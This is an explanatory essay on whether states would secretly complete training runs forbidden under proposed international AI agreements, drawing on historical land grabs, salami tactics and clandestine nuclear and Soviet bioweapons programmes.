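# Fait accompli strategies and secret races to finish prohibited AI training

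## What is a fait accompli, and what would one look like in AI?

A fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact", is a gain that one side takes first and leaves the other side to accept or reverse. The standard case in international politics is a land grab, in which troops cross a border overnight, occupy an island or a few villages, and stop. The neighbour must then either accept the loss or risk a war to undo it. In arms control, the equivalent is a state that builds a forbidden weapon in secret and reveals it once it works. Researchers who want an international agreement to limit AI development worry that a state could similarly sign the agreement, train a forbidden AI system anyway, and present the other parties with the result.

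The political scientist Dan Altman explains the idea with a wallet in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017). A thief can shoot the owner and take the wallet, demand it at gunpoint, or grab it and run. Shooting is brute force, after which the owner's wishes no longer matter. Demanding the wallet is coercion, which works only if the owner decides to hand it over. Grabbing it is a fait accompli. The owner can still give chase, but the thief is betting that the owner won't think a wallet is worth a fight. That bet depends on the gain being limited, since someone who snatched a child should expect a more determined pursuit. By Altman's count, states since 1918 have gained territory far more often by grabbing it than by extracting it with threats.

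The economist Thomas Schelling drew a distinction in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that helps explain the advantage of grabbing first. Deterrence uses a threat to keep another state from acting, while compellence uses a threat to make it change or undo something. The deterring side can draw a line and wait, for years if necessary, and an opponent who never crosses the line can pretend it never meant to. Compellence is harder because the side making the demand has to move first, set a deadline, and keep up the pressure until the other complies, and the other has to back down publicly. A completed act moves the defender from deterrence to compellence, since it now has to get the attacker to leave instead of discouraging an attack.

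The distinction is slightly less clear in AI. If inspectors discover a forbidden project halfway through, a demand to stop is already compellent. But it is about the mildest compellent demand, since the violator can comply by switching off machines while inspectors watch. A demand to give up the finished model and every copy of it would require much more of the violator.

### Training runs, weights and compute

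A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random, and a computer adjusts them repeatedly, using a large amount of data, for instance to improve the model's predictions of the next word in a text. This process is called a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, which includes later fine-tuning of an existing model.

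When a training run ends, anyone who has the files containing the model's weights can copy them. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. An unfinished run also has some value, because developers save the weights at intervals, but the full gain comes at the end.

Compute means the chips used to train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They often measure stocks of chips in H100 equivalents (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia chip that performs about 989 trillion of these operations a second at the precision common in AI work. A chip that is three times as fast counts as three H100e. The world had around 20 million H100e in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use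 most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### The MIRI draft

Two groups have worked out in detail what an agreement might forbid. One is Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards it until it can be made safe, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto on its Executive Council, and a technical body would handle inspections. Parties would move every cluster of more than 16 H100e, roughly $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities and track new chips from the factory onwards. They would also restrict research into better training methods,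 because the draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The draft allows responses to violations ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, attacks on the facilities involved.

The limits on training are numerical:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a run needs approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* specifies that both American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to agree.
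- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may further train an existing model, including one that predates the agreement.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model at all, apart from special cases that the technical body authorises.

A run is prohibited, then, if it crosses either of the upper two lines without authorisation. Both lines are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The lines are deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and Scher and colleagues would rather stop too early than too late.

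Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half their top speed when they price training runs. At that rate, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and about five months to reach the 10^23 limit on further training. Twenty thousand H100s, a thousandth of the world's stock, would pass 10^24 in 28 hours.

A state could therefore break the letter of the treaty very quickly, but it might gain almost nothing, since a run just over the limit would probably produce a weaker model than those already in wide use. A run a thousand times larger, which might give it an advantage, would occupy the same 20,000 chips for more than three years. The larger run is the violation that matters here, and how long a state could keep it hidden depends mostly on how many chips it managed to hide.

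Scher and colleagues explain that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one exists, governments must police what people run as well as what they train, which is more invasive. They also concede that a country that decided to break their draft agreement might move fast, because the agreement leaves the chips in existence to preserve the use of today's AI. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

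The other feature works against anyone attempting a fait accompli. Under the draft, the parties would presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Land grabs that succeed do so because the victim can convince itself that the loss is tolerable. A state that took the draft's presumption seriously would struggle to see a finished model as a tolerable loss.

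### Plan A

The second proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI development. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments act in time and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan centres on what Axios' *First look* (2026) reported as a "verified slowdown" by the two countries.

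Plan A's mechanisms resemble MIRI's at first. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. All new training stops while they negotiate. The plans then diverge, because training resumes under Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a cap on capability that both countries raise at the same rate and at the same time until the mid-2030s. They then pause with AI at about the level of the best human experts and spend years working out how to make anything stronger safe. Companies publish how they train their models but keep the weights closed. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes one of the scenario's reasons for this, which is that a covert project could use published weights to try to reach superintelligence quickly.

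What counts as a prohibited run would change as the plan went on. During the opening halt, it would be any new training run. Later, it would be a run that pushed a model past the current capability ceiling, or one on chips that a government had never declared. If the plan worked, those undeclared chips would be about 1.5% of the existing stock, according to an estimate in Astral Codex Ten. A capability ceiling is also hard to enforce during a run, because inspectors can count operations as they happen but can't be sure what a model can do until there is a model to test. A capability ceiling therefore seems more likely than a limit on operations to leave the other parties facing a finished model.

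Plan A addresses the possibility that the deal collapses. Compute would keep growing under the deal (the scenario has an American cap of 5 billion H100e in 2032, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*), so a renewed race would go faster than the one the deal interrupted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the data centres built after the deal should therefore be destroyed if it fails. In the scenario, each side puts its new data centres within the other's military reach, so that neither can keep them after a breakdown. Destroying them would remove the extra chips but would not affect model weights that someone had already copied elsewhere.

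The two groups disagree about which arrangement is safer. The AI Futures Project fears that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so, and that a longer halt gives a cheat more time. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, praises the scenario but doubts it would work as written. He expects that people using AI for safety work would converge on wrong answers, and hopes the attempt would frighten governments into a full stop. The MIRI draft keeps the permitted level roughly where it was, so even a cheating state's slow secret project gains ground, while under Plan A the level rises and a covert project has to outpace open ones with many more chips.

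### Where things stand in December 2026

Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no political will for theirs, and Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). No binding international limit on AI training appears to exist. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but developers who meet those duties may continue training.

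The White House accord of 29 September 2026 differs again, because President Trump signed it with six AI companies rather than with another state. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even then, it would be American regulation of companies, so there would be no promise between states to break.

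In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The proposed subjects for negotiation are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, but not a cap on training.

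So no state can commit this violation yet, and any judgement about it has to rely on older cases, models and forecasts. The question is also separate from the general one of why states cheat. Under the MIRI draft, a government that wanted a forbidden model could not get one by withdrawing openly, because withdrawal takes twelve months' notice, during which the other parties may ensure that it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. It would have to cheat, and it might have many motives for doing so, the obvious one being distrust of the other side.

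The narrower question here is whether the difficulty of undoing a finished training run gives a state bound by such an agreement a reason to finish one in secret. Suppose the state expects the other parties to find out eventually. If they could undo a finished run as easily as they could stop an unfinished one, finishing before they noticed would give it no protection. If a finished run is harder to undo, the state might lose everything by being discovered in the last month of training but rather little by being discovered a month later, which would give it a reason to hurry and to hide.

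## How often do states keep what they seize?

No state has yet broken a treaty limiting AI training, but states have taken each other's land often enough for researchers to count the cases. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) sorts territorial gains since 1918 by the method the challenger used. He counts an attempt to take a small part of another state as a land grab, and an attempt to take all of it as brute force. So Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 was a land grab, while Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was brute force. A coerced cession requires a threat followed by a handover, as when Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938.

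A manuscript of Altman's 2017 article lists 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions between 1918 and 2015. The published article extends the period to 2016 and lists 112 and 13, according to a summary on the political science site Poliscidata. In both versions, land grabs outnumber coerced cessions by nearly nine to one. Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth's Dickey Center. That total covers more than land grabs, so it doesn't update the earlier figures.

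The nine-to-one ratio compares gains, so it doesn't show how often each method succeeds. Threats to extract territory could rarely work, or states could rarely make them. States might plausibly prefer to grab territory for a few reasons. A threat has to be believed, whereas a state can seize land without being credible (though Altman adds that credibility helps it keep the land afterwards). A threat also gives up surprise and allows the owner time to send troops. Finally, giving in to a threat can do more damage to the victim's pride and reputation. A government that hands over a province on demand has visibly submitted and may expect more demands, but one that declines to fight for a province it has already lost can go on protesting for decades.

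The last reason is that a grab changes who has to start the fighting. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021/22) quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". We can't tell from the counts alone which of these reasons matters most. Surprise would matter at least as much in AI as on a border, since a government that asked the other parties for permission to exceed a training limit would be telling them where to look.

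### How long the gains last

In the manuscript, the challenger still held the territory at the end of the dispute in 52 of the 105 seizures, or about half. In 42 cases it held the territory for ten years without interruption, a count that excludes seizures too recent to have lasted that long. Of the 77 initial seizures, 28 led to war, or a little over a third.

Those odds are poor for a strategy meant to avoid war, but they average over cases with very different risks. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, some repeat seizures of the same island, and only one, Argentina's landing on the Falklands in 1982, provoked a war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman describes challengers learning to pick such targets. Before 1945, they often started a war and then occupied large territories.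 More recently, they have tended to seize small regions first and then try to avoid war, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

The retention rate therefore reflects targets that challengers chose because they looked easy to keep. A state that seized territory at random would presumably keep it less often. The same caution applies to violations of an AI agreement, because a violator would also choose a time when success looked likely.

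### Threats to undo a grab

Victims who want their territory back without a war have to rely on compellence, the use of threats to make the other state withdraw, and Altman finds that it almost never works. The manuscript records one success, in 1937, when the Soviet Union gave up islands in the Amur River under Japanese pressure.

Onishi's (大西) *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* (2023), or "Compellence and coercive diplomacy as a response to faits accomplis", examines the same problem beyond territory. It comes from the National Institute for Defense Studies, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. From an existing dataset of 210 military threats between 1918 and 2001, Onishi took the 104 made after the Second World War and reconstructed each one to see whether it demanded the reversal of an accomplished change. Ten cases qualified. The change had to be complete and concern foreign policy,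 and the state behind it had to want to keep the result, which rules out hostages and captured ships.

| Accomplished change | Who demanded its reversal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia occupies the Buraimi oasis, 1952 | Britain | Britain retook it by force in 1955 |
| Egypt nationalises the Suez Canal, 1956 | Britain and France | They attacked, then stopped under US and Soviet pressure; Egypt kept the canal |
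| Soviet Union puts missiles in Cuba, 1962 | United States | The Soviet Union removed them in return for concessions |
| Pakistan occupies part of the Rann of Kutch, 1965 | India | Pakistan left under a ceasefire, then won the area in arbitration |
| Egypt closes the Strait of Tiran, 1967 | Israel | Israel reopened it by war |
| Israel holds Sinai after the 1967 war | Egypt, from 1969 | The fighting ended in a ceasefire with Israel still in place |
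| Syria moves anti-aircraft missiles into the Bekaa Valley, 1981 | Israel | Israel destroyed them in 1982 |
| Argentina occupies the Falklands, 1982 | Britain | Britain retook them |
| Iraq annexes Kuwait, 1990 | United States | A coalition expelled Iraq |
| Eritrea occupies Badme, 1998 | Ethiopia | Ethiopia retook it in 1999 |

Cuba is the only success of the ten cases. The success rate for all post-war threats in the dataset, whatever they demanded, was 33.3%. One in ten is much lower, but such a small sample is weak evidence of a real difference. If the true rate were one in three, a sample of ten would still have at most one success about a tenth of the time.

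The study offers three explanations for the nine failures. In five cases, the state that made the change thought its opponent lacked the will to use force. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, thought even the Anglo-French ultimatum over Suez was a bluff. Argentina had prepared no defence of the Falklands against a British counter-attack, and repeated American warnings that the British were coming did not change its mind. Several governments expected the United States to restrain its ally, as Syria did over the Bekaa missiles.

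In seven cases, including some of the same ones, the state thought it could cope if fighting broke out. Pakistan and Israel had good grounds for thinking so. Egypt's Nasser knew he couldn't beat Britain and France in open battle, so he planned a guerrilla war, which he never had to fight. The other four states were wrong. Saddam Hussein, for example, believed he could drive the Americans out if Iraq lost no more than four soldiers for each American soldier lost.

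The third explanation is that success itself makes leaders less willing to give back what they seized. The Argentine junta had planned to land, remove the British garrison and officials, withdraw, and then negotiate over the islands' status. Cheering crowds changed its mind, and it promised never to leave. Nasser would probably have lost power if he had handed back the canal. Onishi finds this mechanism in only those two cases, both times alongside one of the other two explanations, so it is unclear whether it would be enough by itself.

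If threats fail because a completed act is harder to give up, a state gains protection by finishing, which matters for prohibited AI training. But Onishi thinks a selection effect explains part of the pattern. Governments that expect a strong response mostly don't attempt a fait accompli, so those that do are disproportionately governments that have already convinced themselves a strong response is unlikely. In at least five of the ten cases, this optimism came before the act. Threats meant to make these governments stop partway might have failed too. The study doesn't resolve this, because it excludes demands to halt a change still under way. Comparing those with demands to reverse a completed change would be the most direct test of whether finishing helps.

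Finishing first gave these states some protection from threats but much less from military force. All nine failed threats involved armed clashes, and in six of those cases force later restored the original position. Including Cuba, the opponent eventually got its way in seven of ten cases.

### What the counts leave out

Both datasets miss attempts that left little trace. A seizure that a government plans but drops when the other side reinforces the border doesn't appear in a list of seizures, and a patrol that crosses a line, meets resistance and goes home may not appear either. This makes land grabs look more successful than they would if every abandoned attempt were included. Altman's coerced cessions come from publicly declared threats, so the count could miss governments that gave way after a private warning, and any such omission makes coercion look rarer than it is. But it would take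 many private cessions to close a gap of nine to one.

Analysts also disagree about what counts as a fait accompli. *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* (Kofman 2020) criticises American defence planners for applying the term to invasions of Taiwan or all three Baltic states. Kofman argues that these would be large wars of conquest, and that the label adds only the idea of conquering faster. Kofman describes the essence of the strategy as "winning without fighting because you expect the other side not to show up". By that standard the Japanese list is too broad, since it includes the annexation of Kuwait, which Altman classes as brute force. Removing Kuwait leaves one success in nine, so the result hardly changes.

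The choice of label can affect which weapons planners buy. Those who imagine a race to conquer a country before help arrives tend to buy weapons to slow the invader. Kofman thinks a government planning a fait accompli gives far less weight to the military balance than to how much it values the prize and whether it expects anyone to fight for it. A small garrison that shows the owner cares about the territory may deter a seizure better than new missiles. Altman likewise favours tripwires, small forces whose presence makes a seizure likely to start a fight.

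Kofman writes that faits accomplis between modern great powers are usually attempts to improve a strategic position, and that the weaker side often makes them. His examples are the Soviet missiles in Cuba and the Russian seizure of Pristina airport in 1999, ahead of NATO-led peacekeepers. This observation is more useful for AI than the land-grab count, because a secretly trained model would resemble the missiles more than a seized island. But two examples are too few to show how often such moves succeed, and the Soviet Union had to take its missiles home, although it got an American promise not to invade Cuba and the withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey.

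States may also have different motives for seizing land than for secretly training a prohibited model. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land mostly can't explain why states have tried to seize it since 1945. They think it happens more often because someone wants to be seen seizing the land, often because of officers' career incentives. A covert project can't impress the public until somebody reveals it, and a government would run one to get the model. The frequency of land grabs is therefore weak evidence about how often states would cheat on an AI agreement. A state might also hold on to a valuable model more stubbornly than to a barren island, although governments have fought hard for barren islands.

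### Would anyone tolerate the gain?

Land grabs easily meet Altman's condition that the gain be limited, but a secret training run might not. A victim accepts the loss of an island because the island isn't worth a war and the victim can still defend everything else.

Russia's behaviour in Ukraine illustrates the difference. After the annexation of Crimea in 2014, Ukraine's interim government told its troops there not to resist, and the United States and the European Union responded mainly with sanctions. When Russia tried to take the capital in February 2022, Ukraine fought and Western governments sent it large quantities of weapons. The second operation was an attempt at brute force, and Altman's retention rate would not have predicted its outcome.

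A bid for decisive superiority in AI would be closer to the second operation. If the finished model gave its owner a lasting military advantage over everyone else, the other parties would have no reason to think their losses would stop there, and they would have to consider acting at once, while they still could. The violator might not care whether they accepted the result. If the model let it disable its rivals' forces or their AI projects, it would have won by brute force. Success would then depend on whether it could get that far before they struck, which can't be judged from Altman's record of what victims tolerate.

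Most conceivable violations fall well short of this, though, and the other parties might not know which kind they had found. A model somewhat better than the permitted ones could help with weapons design or cyberattacks without deciding a war. Its owner would have reason to describe it as modest, and a rival that wanted to avoid a confrontation might accept this. Land seizures are easier to assess because both sides can see how much territory was taken. Uncertainty about a model's abilities could also make a confrontation more likely, if a frightened government assumed the worst. The MIRI draft's presumption that violators are after superintelligence is meant to produce that reaction.

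The presumption would probably work better against large runs than small ones. A government might risk war over a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, but it seems less likely to do so over a run slightly above the limit.

### Salami tactics

Maass studies "salami tactics", the strategy of repeatedly staying on the small side of that line. The term goes back to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader who claimed to have cut away his rivals' party like slices of sausage. Maass uses it to mean a series of limited faits accomplis against an established rival, each too small to justify major retaliation, with the prospect of more to come.

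The theory rests on a simple game. A state decides whether to take a slice, and its rival decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. Suppose the slice costs the rival an amount *i*, and the rival fears further losses worth *x* if it lets the matter go. Retaliating costs *r* and has a probability *v* of reversing the gain. The rival should then accept the loss when

*r* > *v* × (*i* + *x*),

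that is, when retaliation costs more than it can expect to save. Some invented numbers show how this works. Let retaliation cost 20 and have an even chance of success. A small breach with *i* = 2 and *x* = 8 gives the rival 5 to save, so it puts up with the breach. A large one with *i* = 100 and *x* = 100 gives it 100 to save, so it retaliates. But if the chance of reversal falls from 50% to 5%, the expected saving from answering the large breach drops to 10, and the rival should accept that too.

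Retaliation therefore becomes more attractive when the gain is larger and less attractive when nobody can reverse it. The game simplifies what would happen in an AI crisis, because it uses a single probability for both the rival's chance of recovering what it has lost and its chance of preventing what it fears next. A government that had no hope of deleting the weights of a model its rival had already trained might still bomb the chips that would train the next one.

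Maass uses the game to derive five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: retaliating would badly hurt the rival, the gain is hard to reverse, the state can take it with little effort or loss, the rival doesn't much fear further losses, and the state itself expects further gains. The American acquisition of Florida from Spain fits all five. President James Madison sent a single agent to encourage rebellion in West Florida in 1810, then annexed the district around Baton Rouge after local rebels seized its fort. The United States took Mobile in 1813. When Britain protested about an incursion into East Florida, Madison disowned its leader but told the governor of Georgia not to make the insurgents give the land back. Spain, whose empire was collapsing elsewhere, ceded all of Florida in 1819.

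Small breaches of a training limit would meet most of these conditions. Retaliation is dangerous among nuclear powers. Each breach would take a large cluster only a day or so, which is little effort for a state that has the chips. The government could blame a careless company or a disputed reading of the rules, much as Madison blamed adventurers and Vladimir Putin blamed local "self-defence groups" in Crimea. A single large run would be harder to explain away. Small breaches might be even more tempting under Plan A's capability ceiling than under a limit on operations, because two governments can disagree in good faith about whether a model is slightly over the ceiling.

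Slicing an AI training run into smaller ones doesn't reduce the total computation. A thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP, each continuing from the weights of the one before, take as many operations as one run of 10^27 FLOP, and so at least as long on the same chips. As Maass points out, frequent and brazen moves also persuade a rival that it faces an opponent with unlimited aims, which raises *x* and makes retaliation more likely.

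Secrecy also complicates the comparison with salami tactics, which normally work in the open. The rival sees each small step, protests, and lets it pass, so the next step starts from a position the rival has already tolerated. A state that hides its breaches doesn't gain this tolerance. If inspectors uncover the tenth training run and the records of the first nine, the other parties will respond to all ten at once. The comparison fits better if the state lets its small breaches come to light and uses each response to judge how far it can go.

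A state might also go ahead when it fully expects punishment. Maass' game allows for this if the gain is valuable enough and reversal is unlikely enough, and Crimea is the example. Putin probably expected sanctions in 2014, though perhaps not such costly ones. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion, and Russia still held the peninsula.

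## What happened to states that built forbidden weapons in secret?

A secret training run would look more like a clandestine nuclear programme than a land grab, which is visible from the first day. There have been enough clandestine nuclear programmes to compare, and most research on them examines why states want the bomb. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Vipin Narang examined how states pursue it and distinguished four strategies. His 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* applies these strategies to the known cases.

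Sprinters build the bomb openly and as fast as they can, because nobody can stop them. Hiders expect an attack or crippling sanctions if anyone finds out, so they put secrecy ahead of speed. They hope to present a finished weapon, which would make attacking them far more dangerous. Sheltered pursuers can be less careful because a great power protects them or tolerates their program. Hedgers stop short of a weapon but collect the technology and skills that would let them build one quickly.

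Narang predicts a state's choice from a handful of questions, which Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out in order:

1. Does the state face an acute security threat? If not, it hedges by developing useful technology with no plan to build a weapon.
2. Does a great power formally guarantee its security? If so, it hedges against losing the guarantee, as Japan does.
3. Do its politicians broadly agree on getting the bomb? If not, it hedges while they argue. Sweden and Switzerland did this until the late 1960s and then gave up.
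4. Could other states stop it by force or economic pressure? If not, it sprints.
5. Does a great power have its own reasons to tolerate the programme? If so, the state shelters behind that power. If not, it hides.

At least 29 states have made some effort to go nuclear, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Of these, 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded. *Seeking The Bomb*, a book review by Switzer (2024), counts ten states that sought the bomb in secret, only one of which succeeded.

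| Strategy | States | Tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 | 3 |
| Hiding | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Taiwan and five others | 10 | 1 |

The perfect scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because a sprinter is by definition a state that nobody can stop, and it's easier to say that a great power sheltered a programme once the programme has succeeded. The hiders' record is more informative, because a state counts as a hider whether or not it succeeds.

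Some of the coding is open to dispute. Abdul Moiz Khan's review of *Seeking the Bomb*, published by a research centre in Islamabad, objects to classing Pakistan as sheltered. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over the nuclear programme, France withheld a reprocessing plant under American pressure, and sanctions returned in 1990, soon after the Soviet army left Afghanistan and Washington stopped needing Pakistan's help there. Khan thinks the United States relaxed its pressure in between because it didn't believe Pakistan could build a bomb. If Pakistan were counted as a hider, hiders would still have succeeded only twice in eleven attempts.

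Narang reports that his model correctly predicts more than 85% of the cases. Switzer considers it a rule of thumb rather than a testable model, partly because Narang starts with states that have already decided they need a bomb and then asks whether they feel threatened. More important here, Shaw points out that Narang studies only states that seriously considered nuclear weapons. The table therefore shows how states fared once they tried to cheat, but it can't show how often states bound by a treaty are tempted to cheat.

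### The one hider that finished

South Africa began its weapons programme in the 1970s. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from both superpowers made the government call off the test. But it kept enriching uranium and built six bombs. The Americans suspected this, and in 1981 the foreign minister, Pik Botha, told them that South Africa's nuclear capabilities were growing, but they had little concrete information. Narang, who calls South Africa "every hider's inspiration", told MIT that American intelligence had poor coverage of the southern hemisphere and that the country was good at disguising what its enrichment plant could do.

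South Africa is an odd model for a state thinking of breaking a treaty, because it didn't break one. It built its bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. International inspectors had no right to enter its enrichment plant during that time. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after dismantling the bombs.

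South Africa never presented the world with a finished weapon either. Its plan was to keep quiet, tell Western governments privately if it faced a serious military threat, and test a bomb openly only if they still refused to help. The plan never got that far. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the bombs in 1993, when they no longer existed. So the only one of these states to finish a weapon in secret never tried to use the supposed advantage of finishing first.

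### How the others were caught

Iraq was a member of the NPT and had regular visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Some of the work went on in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, and the inspectors who visited the complex did not notice it.

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The 1991 ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere, and that June a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Inspectors then destroyed what they found, and little of the programme remained long before the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had probably been within a few years of a bomb. If Saddam Hussein had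 not invaded Kuwait, or had invaded later, Iraq might have become Narang's second example of a state that hid its programme until it had a bomb.

Libya, also an NPT member, bought enrichment equipment from a black-market network run by a Pakistani scientist. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Muammar Gaddafi was already negotiating with both governments in secret. He gave up the programme that December, and American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee.

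Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israeli intelligence reportedly obtained photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer, and Israeli jets destroyed the building in September 2007. Narang told MIT that President Bashar al-Assad "came within weeks of the finish line". The finish line must mean a working reactor, since producing enough plutonium for a bomb would have taken much longer. Israeli leaders wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards would have scattered radioactive material. An approaching point of no return can therefore push the enforcer, as well as the violator, to act faster.

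Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence. In January 1988 the deputy head of its nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, fled to America. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor it would have used to produce plutonium, and did not need force to do so.

A lost war exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, a compromised supplier exposed Libya's, and a careless official exposed Syria's. Routine inspections of declared sites hadn't exposed any of them. An AI project would also have insiders who might talk, and a state that bought smuggled chips would have suppliers who might be under surveillance. A state that made its own chips could avoid the risk from suppliers.

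Hiding a weapons program may still have been a reasonable choice, even though nine in ten attempts failed. Narang thinks leaders often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime" if they get caught. Assad lost a reactor and stayed in power for another 17 years. If the worst likely outcome is ending up back where they started, even a small chance of success may be worth taking.

### A programme that everyone knew about

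North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. By 1992, inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, it froze its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of new power reactors. Shaw notes that North Korea pursued uranium enrichment while the deal was in force, and that the United States was late in meeting its own commitments. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea over enrichment in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

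Other governments therefore had about 14 years' warning before North Korea's nuclear test and still didn't prevent it. Narang attributes this to China's protection, without which he thinks North Korea would have failed. As Switzer summarises the argument, Chinese leaders could have stopped the programme but accepted a nuclear-armed neighbour in exchange for keeping American and South Korean forces at a distance. North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul, which made attacking it frightening whether or not it had a bomb.

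North Korea's case complicates the idea that a state building a weapon in secret is safe only once it has finished. Nobody has attacked the country's nuclear sites, either before or since its first nuclear test in 2006, so it's hard to attribute their safety to the finished weapon. Discovering a secret program early helps only if someone is both able and willing to act on it.

An ally of the United States or China might hope for similar treatment under an AI agreement. Either patron could use its veto under the MIRI draft to slow a collective response. But China could tolerate a North Korean bomb partly because its own arsenal was much larger. A government that believed a secretly trained model might escape its makers' control would have less reason to protect anyone who trained one.

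### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Unlike these states, the Soviet Union was a great power breaking a treaty it had helped to create. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, along with the United States and the United Kingdom.

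In April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian pharmaceutical institutes and factories. It employed 30,000–40,000 people at its height, and more worked in military laboratories. It included five major research institutes, three pilot plants and five production plants that could switch from civilian products to weapons. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist several antibiotics at once. The programme violated the convention for about 17 years, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

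The first strong clue to the secret Soviet biological weapons program came in April 1979, when anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said publicly that it suspected a weapons laboratory, but some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted over a decade.

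In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, confirmed his account after moving to the United States in 1992. British and American leaders raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private and mostly kept it out of the news to avoid endangering his reforms or other arms-control talks. Foreign experts eventually visited some of the institutes but never got into the main military laboratories.

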